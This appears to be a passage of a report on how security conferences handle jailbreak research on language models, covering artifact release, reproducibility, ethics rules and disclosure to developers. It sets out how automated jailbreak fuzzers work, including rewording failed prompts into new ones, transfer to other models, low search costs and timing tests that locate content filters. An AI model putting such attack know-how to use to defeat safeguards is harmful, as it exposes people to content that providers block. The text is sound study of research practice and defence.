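| Paper | Public material | Where | Availability check at that year's conference |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LLM-Fuzzer* | Code, handwritten jailbreaks, questions, labelled answers, judge | GitHub, Hugging Face | Voluntary |
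| *Don't Listen To Me* | Code, 448 jailbreaks, 161 questions, human labels | GitHub | Voluntary |
| *Do Anything Now* | Dataset of collected prompts | Hugging Face | Voluntary |
| *Papillon* | Code and set-up instructions | Zenodo | Compulsory |

The clearest difference between the voluntary and compulsory years is where the files are stored. Neither GitHub release from 2024 would meet USENIX's current storage rule, although Zhiyuan Yu and colleagues linked to a fixed version of their files, so readers can tell which version the paper used. The code for *Papillon*, published in 2025, is in a permanent archive. The 2024 papers also came with public code, so the rule may have improved the permanence of artifacts more than their openness, though one 2025 paper can't establish a trend.

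The 2024 papers made opposite choices about which material to withhold. Zhiyuan Yu and colleagues published the jailbreaks but kept the models' answers in a restricted folder. Readers who want the answers must explain how they plan to use them, and the researchers decide case by case. *GPTFUZZER* (Jiahao Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023), as *LLM-Fuzzer* was first called, published labelled answers from three models but withheld the jailbreaks that the program had found.

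Both choices are defensible. The jailbreaks in *Don't Listen To Me* were already circulating online, so hiding them would have achieved little, whereas a fuzzer's best prompts are new. Harmful answers can upset a reader or contain usable instructions, but they do not help anyone jailbreak another model. But a reviewer who applied either paper's reasoning to the other would have asked for a different release. A rule that accepts "adversarial risk" as a reason to withhold files does not specify which files pose that risk.

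### LLM-Fuzzer's promise and its repository

In their conference paper, Jiahao Yu and colleagues say they will share the jailbreaks they discovered for research only, and only with people who have verified educational email addresses. In the instructions for their code, which survive in another GitHub user's copy of the repository, they offer the jailbreaks to interested researchers who write to them, without mentioning an educational address. The two statements are compatible if they check addresses when people write. But programmers see the looser offer first, and it doesn't exclude people in industry. Read strictly, the paper's rule would exclude a safety researcher at a company but admit any student.

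Almost everything else is public. The repository has the fuzzing program, the handwritten jailbreaks it starts from, the test questions and the labelled answers. Running the program downloads the judge automatically. The researchers point out that users can generate their own jailbreaks with the code.

The access rule therefore protects one set of results but leaves the method open to anyone. Someone with some programming skill could have run the search for prompts that work on many questions for about $11, without the researchers' permission. Withholding the prompts still has real benefits, though smaller ones than the phrase "controlled release" suggests. It keeps the prompts from the much larger group of people who can paste text into a chatbot but can't run a program, and it spares developers a public list of prompts that already work on their products.

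The instructions also describe a sample run against Llama 2 that should produce results identical to those in an example folder. If that folder holds the run's output, at least a few machine-made jailbreaks are public after all.

Timing limited what any conference could have done about this. The preprint went online on September 19, 2023, and the researchers were updating public code by October 21. They also announced a live demonstration of the attack at the Geekcon 2023 conference that month. By the time USENIX published the paper in August 2024, others had been able to copy the program for about ten months.

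Publishing the data let outsiders find wrong labels that they could not have found otherwise. The repository's FAQ includes a question about these labels. Yu and colleagues reply that some answers were hard to label, that reading so much toxic text was stressful, and that they will correct errors people report. They also acknowledge that the judge works badly on some questions and in other languages. These problems qualify the judge's 96.16% agreement with human labels.

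### Evaluating Don't Listen To Me

The artifact appendix of *Don't Listen To Me*, published with the 2024 USENIX proceedings, illustrates what evaluators do with a jailbreak paper. Zhiyuan Yu and colleagues list three claims and an experiment for each. Together the experiments take 25 minutes of human work and eight minutes of computing on an ordinary machine with 16 gigabytes of memory.

In the first experiment, the evaluator opens two spreadsheets, confirms that they contain 448 jailbreaks in five categories and 161 harmful questions covering six kinds of misuse, and runs a script that counts their words and tokens. The counts should match those in the paper.

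In the second, the evaluator uses their own access keys to send jailbreaks and questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2. The test succeeds if the program creates a folder and fills it with answers. The instructions don't require the evaluator to compare those answers with the originals. The experiment is allotted two minutes of computing, whereas pairing every jailbreak with every question, five times on each of three models, would produce about 1.08 million answers. A short run can show that the script works, but it provides little evidence of how often the jailbreaks succeed.

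The third experiment produces the paper's main figures. Its scripts take the labels that the researchers had already assigned to the original answers and calculate success rates by type of jailbreak, type of question and model. One script measures the correlation between a jailbreak's length and its success. It should print a coefficient of about 0.207, and the appendix gives the expected value to fifteen decimal places.

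Such precision is possible because the third experiment only repeats the arithmetic on saved labels and never queries a language model. The test is worthwhile because it would catch a faulty formula or a table that does not match the data, and it will still work after all three models become unavailable. But it does not check the most doubtful step, a person's decision that an answer was harmful. To check that, an evaluator would have to request the restricted answers and relabel some of them.

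The appendix also shows how release decisions can be inconsistent. The last script picks out the jailbreaks that scored above set thresholds on all three models, and the researchers list the row numbers of the four it should find. Anyone can use those numbers to find the strongest prompts of 2023 in the public spreadsheet, even though the answers are available only through a request form.

USENIX's standard form has a heading for security, privacy and ethical concerns. Zhiyuan Yu and colleagues use it to warn readers about offensive content and to say that running the artifact won't harm a computer. The second assurance makes sense because artifacts in this field include malware, and USENIX Security still asks authors to flag any that carry out malicious or destructive operations so that evaluators can take precautions before installing them. The risk from a jailbreak comes from what people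 do with the text, since it doesn't endanger the evaluator's machine.

### Where the check breaks

Commercial models cause the most lasting problem. An evaluator can download Llama 2 and test the same model the researchers attacked, now or in ten years. GPT-3.5 runs on OpenAI's computers, and the company decides how long to offer each version. Jiahao Yu and colleagues name the exact version they attacked, gpt-3.5-turbo-0125, which helps for as long as OpenAI keeps it running. Testing the attack on a later version provides new evidence about that version, but even if the attack fails there, the original result may still have been correct.

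Even the results on Llama 2 depend partly on ChatGPT, a commercial service that rewords the prompts. Yu and colleagues fixed the program's random choices and turned off random word choice in the models for the sample run in their repository, but a change at OpenAI could still alter every prompt the search tries. Software updates can also affect the results. The researchers had to patch their program after the maintainers of FastChat, a tool for running language models, removed Llama 2's official safety instructions from the tool. They also warn that processing several questions at once, which is faster, can change the results slightly.

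Randomness is easier to handle, because researchers can report how much it affects their results. Jiahao Yu and colleagues ran each experiment five times. Against GPT-3.5, the fuzzer succeeded on an average of 96.85 questions out of 100, with a standard deviation of 1.85, and needed 225 queries per question, with a standard deviation of 39. An evaluator who needed 250 queries per question would have no reason to doubt the paper. Without the repeated runs, evaluators would have no principled way to set the tolerance that a "reproduced" badge requires.

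But that tolerance applies to the full experiment, which evaluators will rarely run. Both the IEEE symposium and NDSS limit evaluation experiments to a day, and NDSS also expects them to run on a desktop computer with eight processor cores and 16 gigabytes of memory unless the authors provide something better. At 225 queries per question, one pass through the GPT-3.5 experiment takes over 22,000 queries. Evaluators could run a smaller test, but small tests are poor at distinguishing success rates. If an evaluator tried ten questions, nine successes would seem to confirm a 97% success rate. A fuzzer with that rate would succeed on at least nine in about 97% of such tests, but one with a rate of only 85% would still do so in about 54%.

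The evaluator also has to send forbidden requests from somebody's account. Deng and colleagues cut back their tests of Ernie because Baidu suspended accounts after repeated failures, and a volunteer checking someone else's paper would face the same problem. Authors could lend the committee an account, but they would then risk having it suspended.

Withheld prompts cause problems mainly after artifact evaluation ends. USENIX lets authors seek the functional and reproduced badges even for files they cannot publish, and forbids committee members to keep copies. The committee can therefore test an unpublished jailbreak, but other researchers can't repeat the test or try the same prompt on a newer model without the authors' help.

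This affects the transfer results in *LLM-Fuzzer*, which test whether prompts developed on some models work on others. Jiahao Yu and colleagues report that their five best prompts together succeeded on more than 80% of questions on seven models that the fuzzer had not used in its search. Running the public code again would produce different prompts. If those transferred badly, the cause might be bad luck in the search or an overstated result, and researchers would need the original prompts to tell which.

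The judge, a trained classifier, is easier to obtain, and other researchers have used it. *Papillon* uses it in its own fuzzer, which makes the two programs somewhat easier to compare, but a systematic error in the judge can inflate the results of both. An evaluation committee that reran each program exactly as supplied would reproduce that error in both sets of results.

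## Ethics sections and research ethics committees

Authors who withhold their jailbreaks because someone might misuse them have made an ethical judgement, which the artifact rules require them to explain only briefly. The conferences' separate ethics rules cover whether the researchers should have done the work and whether they should publish it. At USENIX Security, these rules grew from one sentence in 2013 to a requirement for a page of analysis in 2026. The page is optional again for 2027.

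### From one sentence to a compulsory page

*Reflection, Education, Consistency*, a study by Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues for the 2026 CCS conference, traces the ethics rules to arguments in the 2000s about whether researchers could infiltrate botnets to study them. Botnets are networks of hijacked computers controlled by a criminal. Program committees were still small enough then to meet in one room and discuss every submission, so they could raise ethical concerns without a formal procedure.

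The Menlo Report of 2012 set out ethical principles for research on information technology, but none of the conferences' calls for papers cited it until 2022. USENIX Security had already included a sentence on research ethics in its 2013 call. NDSS followed in 2015, and CCS and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy did so in 2017.

In 2021 the IEEE symposium accepted a paper known as "Hypocrite Commits". For the paper, researchers at the University of Minnesota had deliberately sent flawed code to the maintainers of the Linux operating system without their consent. The maintainers objected, and the argument became public. The IEEE symposium and USENIX Security both set up research ethics committees the following year. Nine of the 20 people Hantke and colleagues interviewed mentioned this paper when explaining why ethics had become so important, although one senior researcher thought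 it had only sped up a change already under way. Submissions have also more than doubled since 2020, which makes informal discussion of every paper impractical.

USENIX Security was the first of the four to make every author write about ethics. For the 2025 conference, USENIX provided an extra page for a "mandatory discussion of ethics considerations" and of its open-science policy. Authors also had to attest that they believed their research and their plans for it after publication were ethical. USENIX required them to consider ethics thoroughly but let them depart from the advice in its accompanying guidelines.

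The rules then changed twice in two years.

| USENIX Security edition | Ethics discussion | Method | If it is missing or inadequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Mandatory section | Left to the authors, with guidelines as a starting point | Many first-round rejections |
| 2026 | Mandatory appendix of up to one page | Stakeholder analysis, or an alternative the authors justify | The chairs may desk-reject the paper |
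| 2027 | Appendix strongly encouraged | Left to the authors, with the 2026 guidelines as a resource | Reviewers may ask for more information |

### What a stakeholder analysis involves

Under the 2026 rules, USENIX asks authors to begin by listing everyone the work might affect, including companies, society and the researchers themselves. For each group, the authors describe the effects of doing the research and, separately, of publishing it. They then explain which harms they reduced, which remain, and why they decided to go ahead. Violating someone's rights counts as a harm even if that person loses nothing tangible.

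The suggested principles, which come from the Menlo Report, can conflict. Beneficence allows authors to weigh harms against benefits, while respect for persons may rule out an action however useful it is. When the two conflict, authors have to explain which they followed. Developers of a jailbreak fuzzer will usually rely on beneficence, arguing that the tool helps defenders more than attackers. That claim is partly empirical, and a one-page ethics section leaves little room to support it.

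USENIX also warns authors against making a decision first and then looking for an ethical argument to support it, and it does not accept a similar published study as sufficient justification. The second point is especially relevant to jailbreaks. The first papers on automated search gave developers evidence that a program could find jailbreaks. Developers may learn much less from a later paper that adds another search method, but its new prompts could be just as useful to an attacker.

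Several examples in the guidelines apply to jailbreak research. Researchers who test a commercial model without the provider's consent should consider the cost to the provider and any effect on other customers, and look for ways to run fewer tests. If they break the terms of service, they should have weighed the risks beforehand, although USENIX lets them leave the details out of the paper. A team that reads hate speech must explain how it looked after its members and show that junior researchers could make their own choices about the work. The guidelines also cover telling vendors about flaws.

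*A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) focuses on the first step, working out who might be affected, and goes through examples from its authors' own laboratory. For jailbreaks, this step can identify people whom a purely technical threat model omits, such as those who label the answers and members of groups that the target model can be made to insult.

### How committees handle flagged papers

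A research ethics committee normally sees only the papers that reviewers flag. One or two of its members read a flagged paper, send the authors questions through the submission site and try to resolve the problem. The committee then makes a recommendation, but the program chairs decide whether to reject the paper. They may also publish it with a statement about its ethics attached.

USENIX Security's first ethics committee, in 2022, consisted of 15 experienced members of the program committee. By 2025 it also included philosophers, whom the conference paired with technical members. The IEEE symposium and NDSS have ethics committees too. CCS leaves ethical questions to its track chairs, each of whom oversees reviewing in one area. A jailbreak paper submitted to the machine-learning track would go to people who know such attacks well. This should help them spot exaggerated claims of harm, but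 they may be so used to harmful prompts that they overlook ethical problems.

Hantke and colleagues found broad support for rejecting unethical work, though mostly as a last resort. Authors can often fix a missing vendor notification during the rebuttal, but they cannot undo the mistreatment of a participant. Problems in jailbreak papers can be only partly fixed, because authors can remove dangerous prompts from the final version but not from a preprint already in circulation. The preprint also won't carry any public statement from the chairs.

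The committees also depend on reviewers noticing a problem. Some interviewees worried that reviewers who concentrate on technical details would miss ethical problems, and one suggested that committees check a random sample of papers. Decisions can also be inconsistent between conferences. One interviewee knew of a paper that one of the four conferences had rejected on ethical grounds and another had accepted.

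A committee usually sees a paper after the experiments are finished. Three junior researchers wanted advice earlier, but at least four senior ones thought the committees lacked the time. Two senior interviewees recalled an advisory service that had closed because few people used it. Late review is a more serious problem for experiments on people than for jailbreak fuzzing, where much of the possible harm comes from publication. Review can still come too late for a fuzzer if the code is already public, as *LLM-Fuzzer*'s was.

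Junior interviewees also said they knew little about how the committees work. USENIX's 2026 chairs published a transparency report between the two submission rounds, and Hantke and colleagues suggest that conferences also share anonymised accounts of papers rejected on ethical grounds. Such accounts would be especially useful for jailbreak research, because authors who see only accepted papers cannot tell what a committee would reject.

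### What the evidence can show

Hantke and colleagues analysed 99 calls for papers, 37 review forms and 12 messages from program chairs. Between April 2025 and January 2026, they also interviewed ten junior researchers and ten researchers who had chaired a program committee, an ethics committee or a track. They searched the four conferences' papers from 2000 to 2024 for terms such as "ethical considerations" and "IRB approval" (approval by a university ethics board).

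In 2024, 22.3% of papers contained at least one of the terms. The share was 28.3% at USENIX Security, 23.0% at the IEEE symposium, 20.7% at NDSS and 16.5% at CCS. Such language was largely absent well into the late 2000s.

The count gives a rough baseline for how often authors discussed ethics before anyone required all of them to, although some may have done so because a reviewer asked. It is a poor measure of quality because a paper can count on the basis of a single phrase. Hantke and colleagues acknowledge that the increase may also reflect a growing number of studies involving human participants. They found no clear link between the trend and either the Menlo Report or the first mentions of ethics in calls for papers. They left out 2025 because USENIX's mandate would have distorted the count, so the figures can't show whether the mandate changed how authors think.

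There is better evidence that many authors missed the new rule. Hantke and colleagues report that USENIX Security rejected over 20% of first-round submissions for 2025, mainly for missing ethics sections. Doupé (2025), in *An Analysis of the Peer Review Process in Security*, quotes the program chairs, who reported rejecting 350 of 2,385 submissions for breaking submission rules, 245 in the first round and 105 in the second. The quoted passage does not give a separate number for ethics sections.

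If both accounts refer to the same rejections, the first round had fewer than 1,225 submissions, and the rejection rate in the second was at most about 9%. Such a steep fall suggests authors learned the rule quickly, but USENIX had also made it clearer. In August 2024, shortly before the first deadline, the list of changes in USENIX's call mentioned an extra page "to discuss" ethics but did not include the word "mandatory", which appears in the website's version. For the second round, USENIX told authors to discuss ethics in a separate section with a fixed title, immediately before the references.

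The first-round rejections are therefore weak evidence of how much unethical research the rule stopped. A careful study could be rejected for omitting the required section, and a few reassuring sentences could be enough to get a careless study through to review.

### The argument over compulsory sections

Supporters of the mandate argue that authors who do not realise that ethics applies to their work are the most likely to cause ethical problems and the most likely to skip an optional section. More than half of the people Hantke and colleagues interviewed said that writing an ethics section helped them reflect. One interviewee had thought more about ethics for USENIX Security's 2025 conference than for any other, and now uses that work as a starting point for new papers. The requirement places little burden on authors because the section has its own page, and a paper with no obvious ethical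 issue may need only a few sentences.

In Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity research is getting new ethics rules*, Huiyun Peng, a co-author of the guide to stakeholder analysis, urges researchers to treat ethics standards as support. Standards are more likely to help if researchers consult them before an experiment, while there is still time to change it.

The complaints are mostly about enforcement. One program chair told Hantke and colleagues that "almost anyone I've talked to hates it", mainly because of desk rejections. Another senior researcher compared the mandate to complicated password rules, which led people to reuse passwords and choose weaker ones. Six interviewees said that some work, such as cryptography, did not need a long ethical discussion. Half complained that conferences keep changing their guidelines, so authors have to rewrite the same material for each venue.

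Two junior researchers described copying text from other papers or having a language model write the section, the sort of minimal compliance that critics predict. Two accounts are too few to show how common this is, but it may be more common than the interviews suggest, because interviewees had little reason to volunteer something so embarrassing. One senior interviewee expected the problem to fade as authors got used to the requirement.

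Several interviewees proposed a checklist like the one at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Hantke and colleagues want to keep the requirement but let authors certify that they are exempt after considering whom their work affects and how, what they did about those effects, and why they went ahead. This would probably help cryptography researchers more than those developing jailbreaks, who could hardly claim an exemption.

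The main arguments for and against compulsory ethics sections don't fit jailbreak papers well. Jailbreak researchers work with requests for malware and hate speech, so they hardly need to be told that ethics is relevant, and they cannot complain that it isn't. A compulsory section is useful if it gets them to state something they might otherwise leave out, such as the harms they could not prevent or their reason for releasing a particular prompt. How well it does this depends more on the questions and the reviewers than on whether the chairs desk-reject papers without a section.

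USENIX dropped the mandate for 2027. Its *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026), in a version dated July 7, lists this first among its main changes but gives no reason. It says most papers using established methods should need only limited ethical analysis, and that authors and reviewers should save their main effort for new or substantial risks. That would be a sensible answer to the complaints about unnecessary paperwork, but it doesn't show that they caused the change.

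USENIX still asks reviewers to evaluate the ethics of every submission, and the chairs and program committee may reject a paper on ethical grounds. Authors whose ethics discussion is inadequate may now be asked for more information. A jailbreak paper could therefore face much the same scrutiny as before if a reviewer thinks to raise ethical concerns.

Under the new wording, a reviewer in 2027 could reasonably call jailbreak fuzzing an established approach and ask for little analysis. But under the 2026 guidelines, which the new call still recommends, authors cannot assume that an earlier paper's reasoning covers theirs. A new fuzzer may use a familiar loop and still find prompts that work on products released since the last study, in which case the method's familiarity is a poor guide to the risk.

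ACM CCS has kept closer to the earlier approach. Its 2026 template refers authors to USENIX's 2026 ethics policy and excludes the ethics section from the page limit. Researchers who move a paper between the two conferences may therefore need a fuller ethics statement for CCS than for USENIX's next edition.

### Ethics boards and researchers in China

University ethics boards mainly review research on human participants. Hantke and colleagues' interviewees said that conferences developed their own procedures partly because many countries have no such boards. Where boards exist, they often lack the technical knowledge to assess security research.

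Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Ethics in Security Research*, surveyed Chinese researchers about ethical principles and ethics boards, and examined how security papers reported board approval. The paper's recommendations, according to Hantke and colleagues, were best practices for each area of research, university courses in ethics, and ethical advice from peer reviewers. It left open how the field should agree on standards and how to give researchers more technical help.

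Conference rules have since changed in ways that suit researchers without an ethics board. ACM CCS tells authors that board approval is neither strictly necessary nor always sufficient. In its 2026 guidelines, USENIX asks authors who have no board to say so if their work would need approval elsewhere. They can still submit, but they have to make the ethical case themselves. Groups with a board have to do the same, because USENIX does not accept approval as a substitute for analysis.

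The survey by Zhang and colleagues came before these rules. Hantke and colleagues' interviews are more recent, but only one of the 20 interviewees worked in China, compared with 11 in the United States. Their findings about resentment or copied statements therefore may not hold for the Chinese groups that develop jailbreak fuzzers.

### Ethics in the sampled papers

Of the seven sampled papers, only *Papillon*, published at USENIX Security, could have included an ethics section because of the 2025 mandate. Five of the others appeared in 2024, and *JailFuzzer* is usually cited from the IEEE symposium, which had no such mandate. Even *Papillon* would have been exempt if it was carried over from 2024 after a major revision, because USENIX encouraged but did not require compliance with the new ethics guidelines for such papers.

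| Paper | Under the 2025 mandate? | Harms its authors would need to consider |
|---|---|---|
| *LLM-Fuzzer* | No, published in 2024 | Distress to the people labelling answers, misuse of new jailbreaks |
| *Don't Listen To Me* | No, published in 2024 | Offensive answers, misuse of a ready-made collection |
| *Making Them Ask and Answer* | No, published in 2024 | Misuse of an attack that needs few queries |
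| *MasterKey* | No, published in 2024 | Heavy testing of live services, misuse of new jailbreaks |
| *Do Anything Now* | No, published in 2024 | Reuse of other people's prompts, misuse of the collection |
| *JailFuzzer* | No, different conference | Harmful images, misuse of the attack |
| *Papillon* | Yes, unless carried over from 2024 | Misuse of new jailbreaks |

The clearest case of harm to researchers is in *LLM-Fuzzer*. The four people who labelled its answers each read at least about 640 a day. The team later mentioned the stress when explaining errors in the labels, so it may have affected the data too. Under the 2026 guidelines, the team would also have been asked what it did to protect its members. Spreading the work over more days might have been better for both the annotators and the labels.

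Approval from an ethics board would not have settled that question for USENIX, or the question of whether to publish the jailbreaks. A board can check whether participants gave informed consent, but the people most at risk from a published attack never took part in the study. Board approval therefore deserves limited weight in a comparison of these papers.

The burden on providers varies too. Jiahao Yu and colleagues' main GPT-3.5 experiment would have taken about 112,500 queries over its five runs, and they estimated the total cost at about $24. They paid OpenAI for this use, so the experiment itself probably did the company little harm. *MasterKey*'s two main rounds of testing sent about three times as many queries to finished chatbots. The later guidelines would have required Deng and colleagues to justify tests of that size.

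Warnings are the easiest precaution to take. *Don't Listen To Me*, by Zhiyuan Yu and colleagues, included a warning about offensive content before the mandate, though USENIX's artifact form had prompted it. Such a warning helps people who would rather not read the material, but it does not stop someone who wants to use it. The paper's controlled release of the models' answers is more relevant to that risk.

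The claimed benefits need more scrutiny than the warnings because almost any attack paper can claim to help defenders. *LLM-Fuzzer* has a reasonable case, since red teams can repeat an automated search whenever a model changes, but attackers can do the same with the public code. To show a net benefit, the paper would need to give some reason to think that defenders will use the search more than attackers, or act on its results sooner. A developer has a head start only if it learns of the jailbreaks before the paper is published.

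## Disclosure to model developers

Researchers usually warn developers through coordinated disclosure, which means reporting a flaw privately and giving the developer time to respond before publishing it. Security researchers developed this practice for ordinary software, and some of its steps don't suit jailbreaks well. The conferences' rules still use its vocabulary of vulnerabilities, vendors and mitigations.

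### From report to publication

Suppose a researcher finds a file that crashes a word processor in a way that lets an attacker take over the computer. The researcher privately sends the file to the program's developer. The company's engineers open it to confirm the flaw, correct the code and send users an update. The researcher then publishes the details, and anyone can check that the updated program opens the file safely. If the company is slow, the researcher usually publishes after a set period anyway, since attackers may find the flaw on their own.

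The first step in disclosing a jailbreak is deciding whom to tell, which is hard because one prompt can work on models from several developers. *LLM-Fuzzer*'s best prompts transferred well to seven models made by six organisations, including Meta, Google, Anthropic and the Chinese company Baichuan. OpenAI had made one of the models used in the search, so a complete report would have gone to at least seven recipients.

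Ordinary software has a similar problem because a flaw in shared code can affect many products. For widespread flaws, USENIX suggests working through an organisation that coordinates disclosure, such as CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. But companies that share faulty code can also share the fix, while seven model developers would each have to retrain or filter their own system.

Confirmation is harder too, because a jailbreak's success depends partly on chance. Deng and colleagues report that 13.63% of *MasterKey*'s queries to Bing Chat succeeded. An engineer at Microsoft who tried a prompt with that success rate ten times would have about a 23% chance of seeing only refusals. A useful report therefore has to give the prompt, the number of attempts, and the exact version of the model.

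Disclosure also depends on the developer agreeing that the jailbroken answer is a fault. Deng and colleagues found ten kinds of prohibited content in four providers' policies. Just four of these were prohibited by every provider, and they were the four used in the attack. Only Baidu prohibited content harmful to national security and unity. The same answer could therefore violate Baidu's policy but not Google's, whereas any software company would accept that its program should not let an attacker take control of the computer.

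Fixing a jailbreak differs from fixing a software flaw. A developer can train a model to refuse the reported prompt, but that may achieve little. In *LLM-Fuzzer*'s first experiment, every success came from rewording prompts that had failed, so the fuzzer can still use a blocked prompt as a seed for new ones.

Researchers recommend correspondingly broad remedies. Deng and colleagues suggest strengthening the model's own resistance, improving the filters around it, checking context to catch encoded requests, and automating stress tests. Yu and colleagues suggest adding the fuzzer's output to the data used for safety training. This work is ongoing, and the developer can never announce that the flaw is gone. The program and a large set of results would therefore probably be more useful to the developer than a single successful prompt.

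*MasterKey* contains one finding that suits the traditional disclosure process. Its timing tests showed roughly where Bard and Bing Chat checked for forbidden content. A provider could hide much of that information by delaying refusals so that they take as long as ordinary answers. The change would be specific and testable, so it would make sense to withhold the details until the provider had made it.

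Publication has different consequences for hosted and downloaded models. OpenAI can change a chatbot on its own computers and protect every user at once, without asking them to install an update. Developers who sell access to fixed, dated versions have less freedom to make such changes because their customers expect those versions to stay the same. Meta cannot change copies of Llama 2 that people have already downloaded, even if researchers wait another three months to publish.

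Researchers still have good reason to tell Meta first. Meta could test whether the same prompts work on a model it has not yet released, and companies that have built products on Llama 2 could add filters. Because early notice helps by giving them time to prepare, researchers can reasonably set a fixed publication date without waiting for a repair.

### What the four conferences require

For its 2026 conference, USENIX expected researchers to report a vulnerability as soon as they discovered it, unless they had strong and convincing reasons to wait. Those reasons had to concern the interests of users or other people, so fear of being scooped would probably not qualify. Reviewers could reject a paper if its authors had told nobody about the vulnerability before submission and did not justify the delay. USENIX also asked authors to state whom they had told and what happened as a result.

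USENIX does not define "vulnerability," but its call for papers lists jailbreaks among the attacks in scope and elsewhere describes prompt injection, a closely related attack, as a vulnerability of machine-learning systems. An author would therefore have a weak case for arguing that the disclosure rule does not cover jailbreaks, though the case would be somewhat stronger for a prompt that had already circulated online for months.

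USENIX's preliminary call for 2027 no longer sets a disclosure rule itself, but encourages authors to consult the 2026 guidelines. Reviewers may still treat failure to notify the developer as an ethical reason for rejection, but authors no longer get a clear warning of this.

For 2025, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P) considered giving vendors 45 to 90 days' notice before publication consistent with authors' ethical obligations. It took the two figures from the policies of CERT, which has long coordinated vulnerability reports, and Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used software. Authors had to describe their disclosure plans in the submission but did not have to contact the vendor before submitting.

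Since 2026, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy has required disclosure by the end of the rebuttal period, and it strongly recommends disclosure before submission. Authors who cannot meet the deadline must email the chairs, who allow more time only in exceptional situations. The symposium explains that it has no conditional acceptance, so reviewers must decide based on what they know by then.

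This rule covers any kind of vulnerability in "deployed systems", which seems to include a commercial chatbot. It is less clear whether it covers a jailbreak tested only on a downloaded model, since the researcher's copy is not deployed to anybody. The symposium separately asks researchers who present new attack tools to discuss how someone could use them to cause harm, so a fuzzer's developers would have to address misuse however reviewers interpret "vulnerability".

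The other two conferences are less specific. The NDSS Symposium says a paper on a "potentially high-impact vulnerability" should report its disclosure or at least discuss a plan for it. NDSS sets no date for disclosure and makes the ethics section optional. ACM CCS requires an ethics section in papers that analyse real-world vulnerabilities, but it mentions responsible disclosure only as an example of a step that reduces harm. CCS follows USENIX's 2026 ethics policy, so it also expects prompt reporting, though it doesn't repeat that expectation in its own rules.

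| Conference | What authors must do | What it recommends or expects | Deadline for telling the vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security 2026 | Justify any delay past submission, or risk rejection | Report on discovery; use a coordinator for widespread flaws | Submission, unless the delay is justified |
| USENIX Security 2027 | No separate disclosure rule | Consult the 2026 guidelines | None in the call |
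| IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy 2027 | Describe disclosure or a plan at submission, and disclose during review | Disclose before submission | End of the rebuttal, with rare exceptions |
| NDSS Symposium 2027 | No firm duty to disclose | Report disclosure or discuss a plan if the flaw may have high impact | None |
| ACM CCS 2026 | Discuss ethics when analysing real-world vulnerabilities | Follow USENIX's 2026 policy | None of its own |

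### How much notice developers get

The practical effect of a deadline depends on how soon publication follows. IEEE S&P's *IEEE Security and Privacy Symposium 2026* and USENIX's call each give the dates for both of that year's review rounds. The table assumes that authors tell the vendor on the last permitted day and submit the final paper on its due date.

| Conference and round | Last day to tell the vendor | Publication | Notice |
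|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE S&P 2026, first | August 25, 2025 | October 17, 2025 | 53 days |
| IEEE S&P 2026, second | February 17, 2026 | April 17, 2026 | 59 days |
| USENIX Security 2026, first | August 26, 2025 | After January 15, 2026 | At least 142 days |
| USENIX Security 2026, second | February 5, 2026 | August 12, 2026 | 188 days |

Both IEEE figures fall within the 45 to 90 days that the symposium had recommended a year earlier, but the newer rule doesn't guarantee either one. That rule dropped the recommended range, which had set the only minimum, though not a binding one. Authors in the first round learned of their acceptance on September 9, 2025, so a team that submitted its final copy immediately could in principle have published about two weeks after telling the developer.

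USENIX gives developers much more time, mainly because it wants authors to report earlier. Authors in its first round could also ask for an embargo until the conference opened on August 12, 2026, which would have extended the notice to 351 days. An embargo might help if a developer was already working on a specific fix, but if no fix was foreseeable, it would mostly delay other researchers.

These figures all assume that the conference paper is the first publication, but jailbreak research often appears elsewhere first. In the first round for IEEE S&P 2026, authors could have posted a preprint on the submission date, June 5, 2025, and contacted the developer 81 days later without missing the rebuttal deadline. They would still have had trouble meeting the symposium's broader requirement that researchers avoid gratuitous harm to users. A deadline tied to the first public version would prevent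 this delay.

The symposium's rule also misses papers that are rejected early. Early rejections went out on July 21, 2025, five weeks before the rebuttal text was due, so their researchers never reached the compulsory disclosure deadline, although rejection did not make their jailbreaks any less effective. The USENIX rule handles this better because the duty to disclose begins when researchers discover the flaw.

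Reviewers also have few ways to check a claim of disclosure. Submissions are anonymous, and the IEEE symposium tells authors to leave out full CVE identifiers, the public catalogue numbers for software flaws, because they could reveal who made the discovery. Jailbreaks rarely have such a number anyway. Reviewers usually have to trust the authors' account, which makes a dated and specific account more valuable.

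### Where developers take reports

A requirement to notify the developer depends on someone there reading the report. Large technology companies have long run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, but most designed them for software. When OpenAI opened its bounty in April 2023, it excluded jailbreaks and other problems with the content of its models' output. It said these were not separate bugs that it could fix directly, and referred researchers to a feedback form instead.

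OpenAI later paid for a narrow class of jailbreaks. In July 2025 it offered $25,000 to the first approved tester who could find a single prompt that got its ChatGPT agent to answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. Anthropic had started a similar programme, open by invitation only, in August 2024. It paid up to $15,000 for jailbreaks that worked across many dangerous topics, and Anthropic raised the maximum to $25,000 in 2025. Anthropic has also accepted safety reports from anyone by email.

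When Google launched a bounty for AI products in October 2025, it excluded jailbreaks and asked people to report them through the product's feedback button, which records the model version and the conversation. Microsoft's bounty for Copilot, its AI assistant, has excluded prompt attacks whose effects only the attacker sees, which include most jailbreaks. Meta has offered a form for reporting risky output from Llama, separate from its bug bounty.

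A company that excludes jailbreaks from its bug bounty won't pay for them, but it can still accept reports, and researchers can still satisfy a conference by sending one. However, a report sent through a feedback form seldom gets the dated reply that authors need if reviewers ask what came of it. Paid programmes favour prompts that defeat a model's strongest safeguards on the most dangerous topics, so researchers whose fuzzer gets a chatbot to produce insults may find no company that will pay for the report.

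Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, the main Chinese developers, also run security response centres that take reports of ordinary software flaws and pay for some of them. It is less clear how these centres would treat a jailbreak of a model such as Baidu's Ernie or Alibaba's Qwen.

Companies often revise their disclosure terms, sometimes for a single model. Researchers should record the terms that applied on the day they reported a jailbreak. Otherwise a later reader can't tell whether the developer ignored a valid report or had already said that it did not handle jailbreaks through such reports.

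### The proposal for shared reporting

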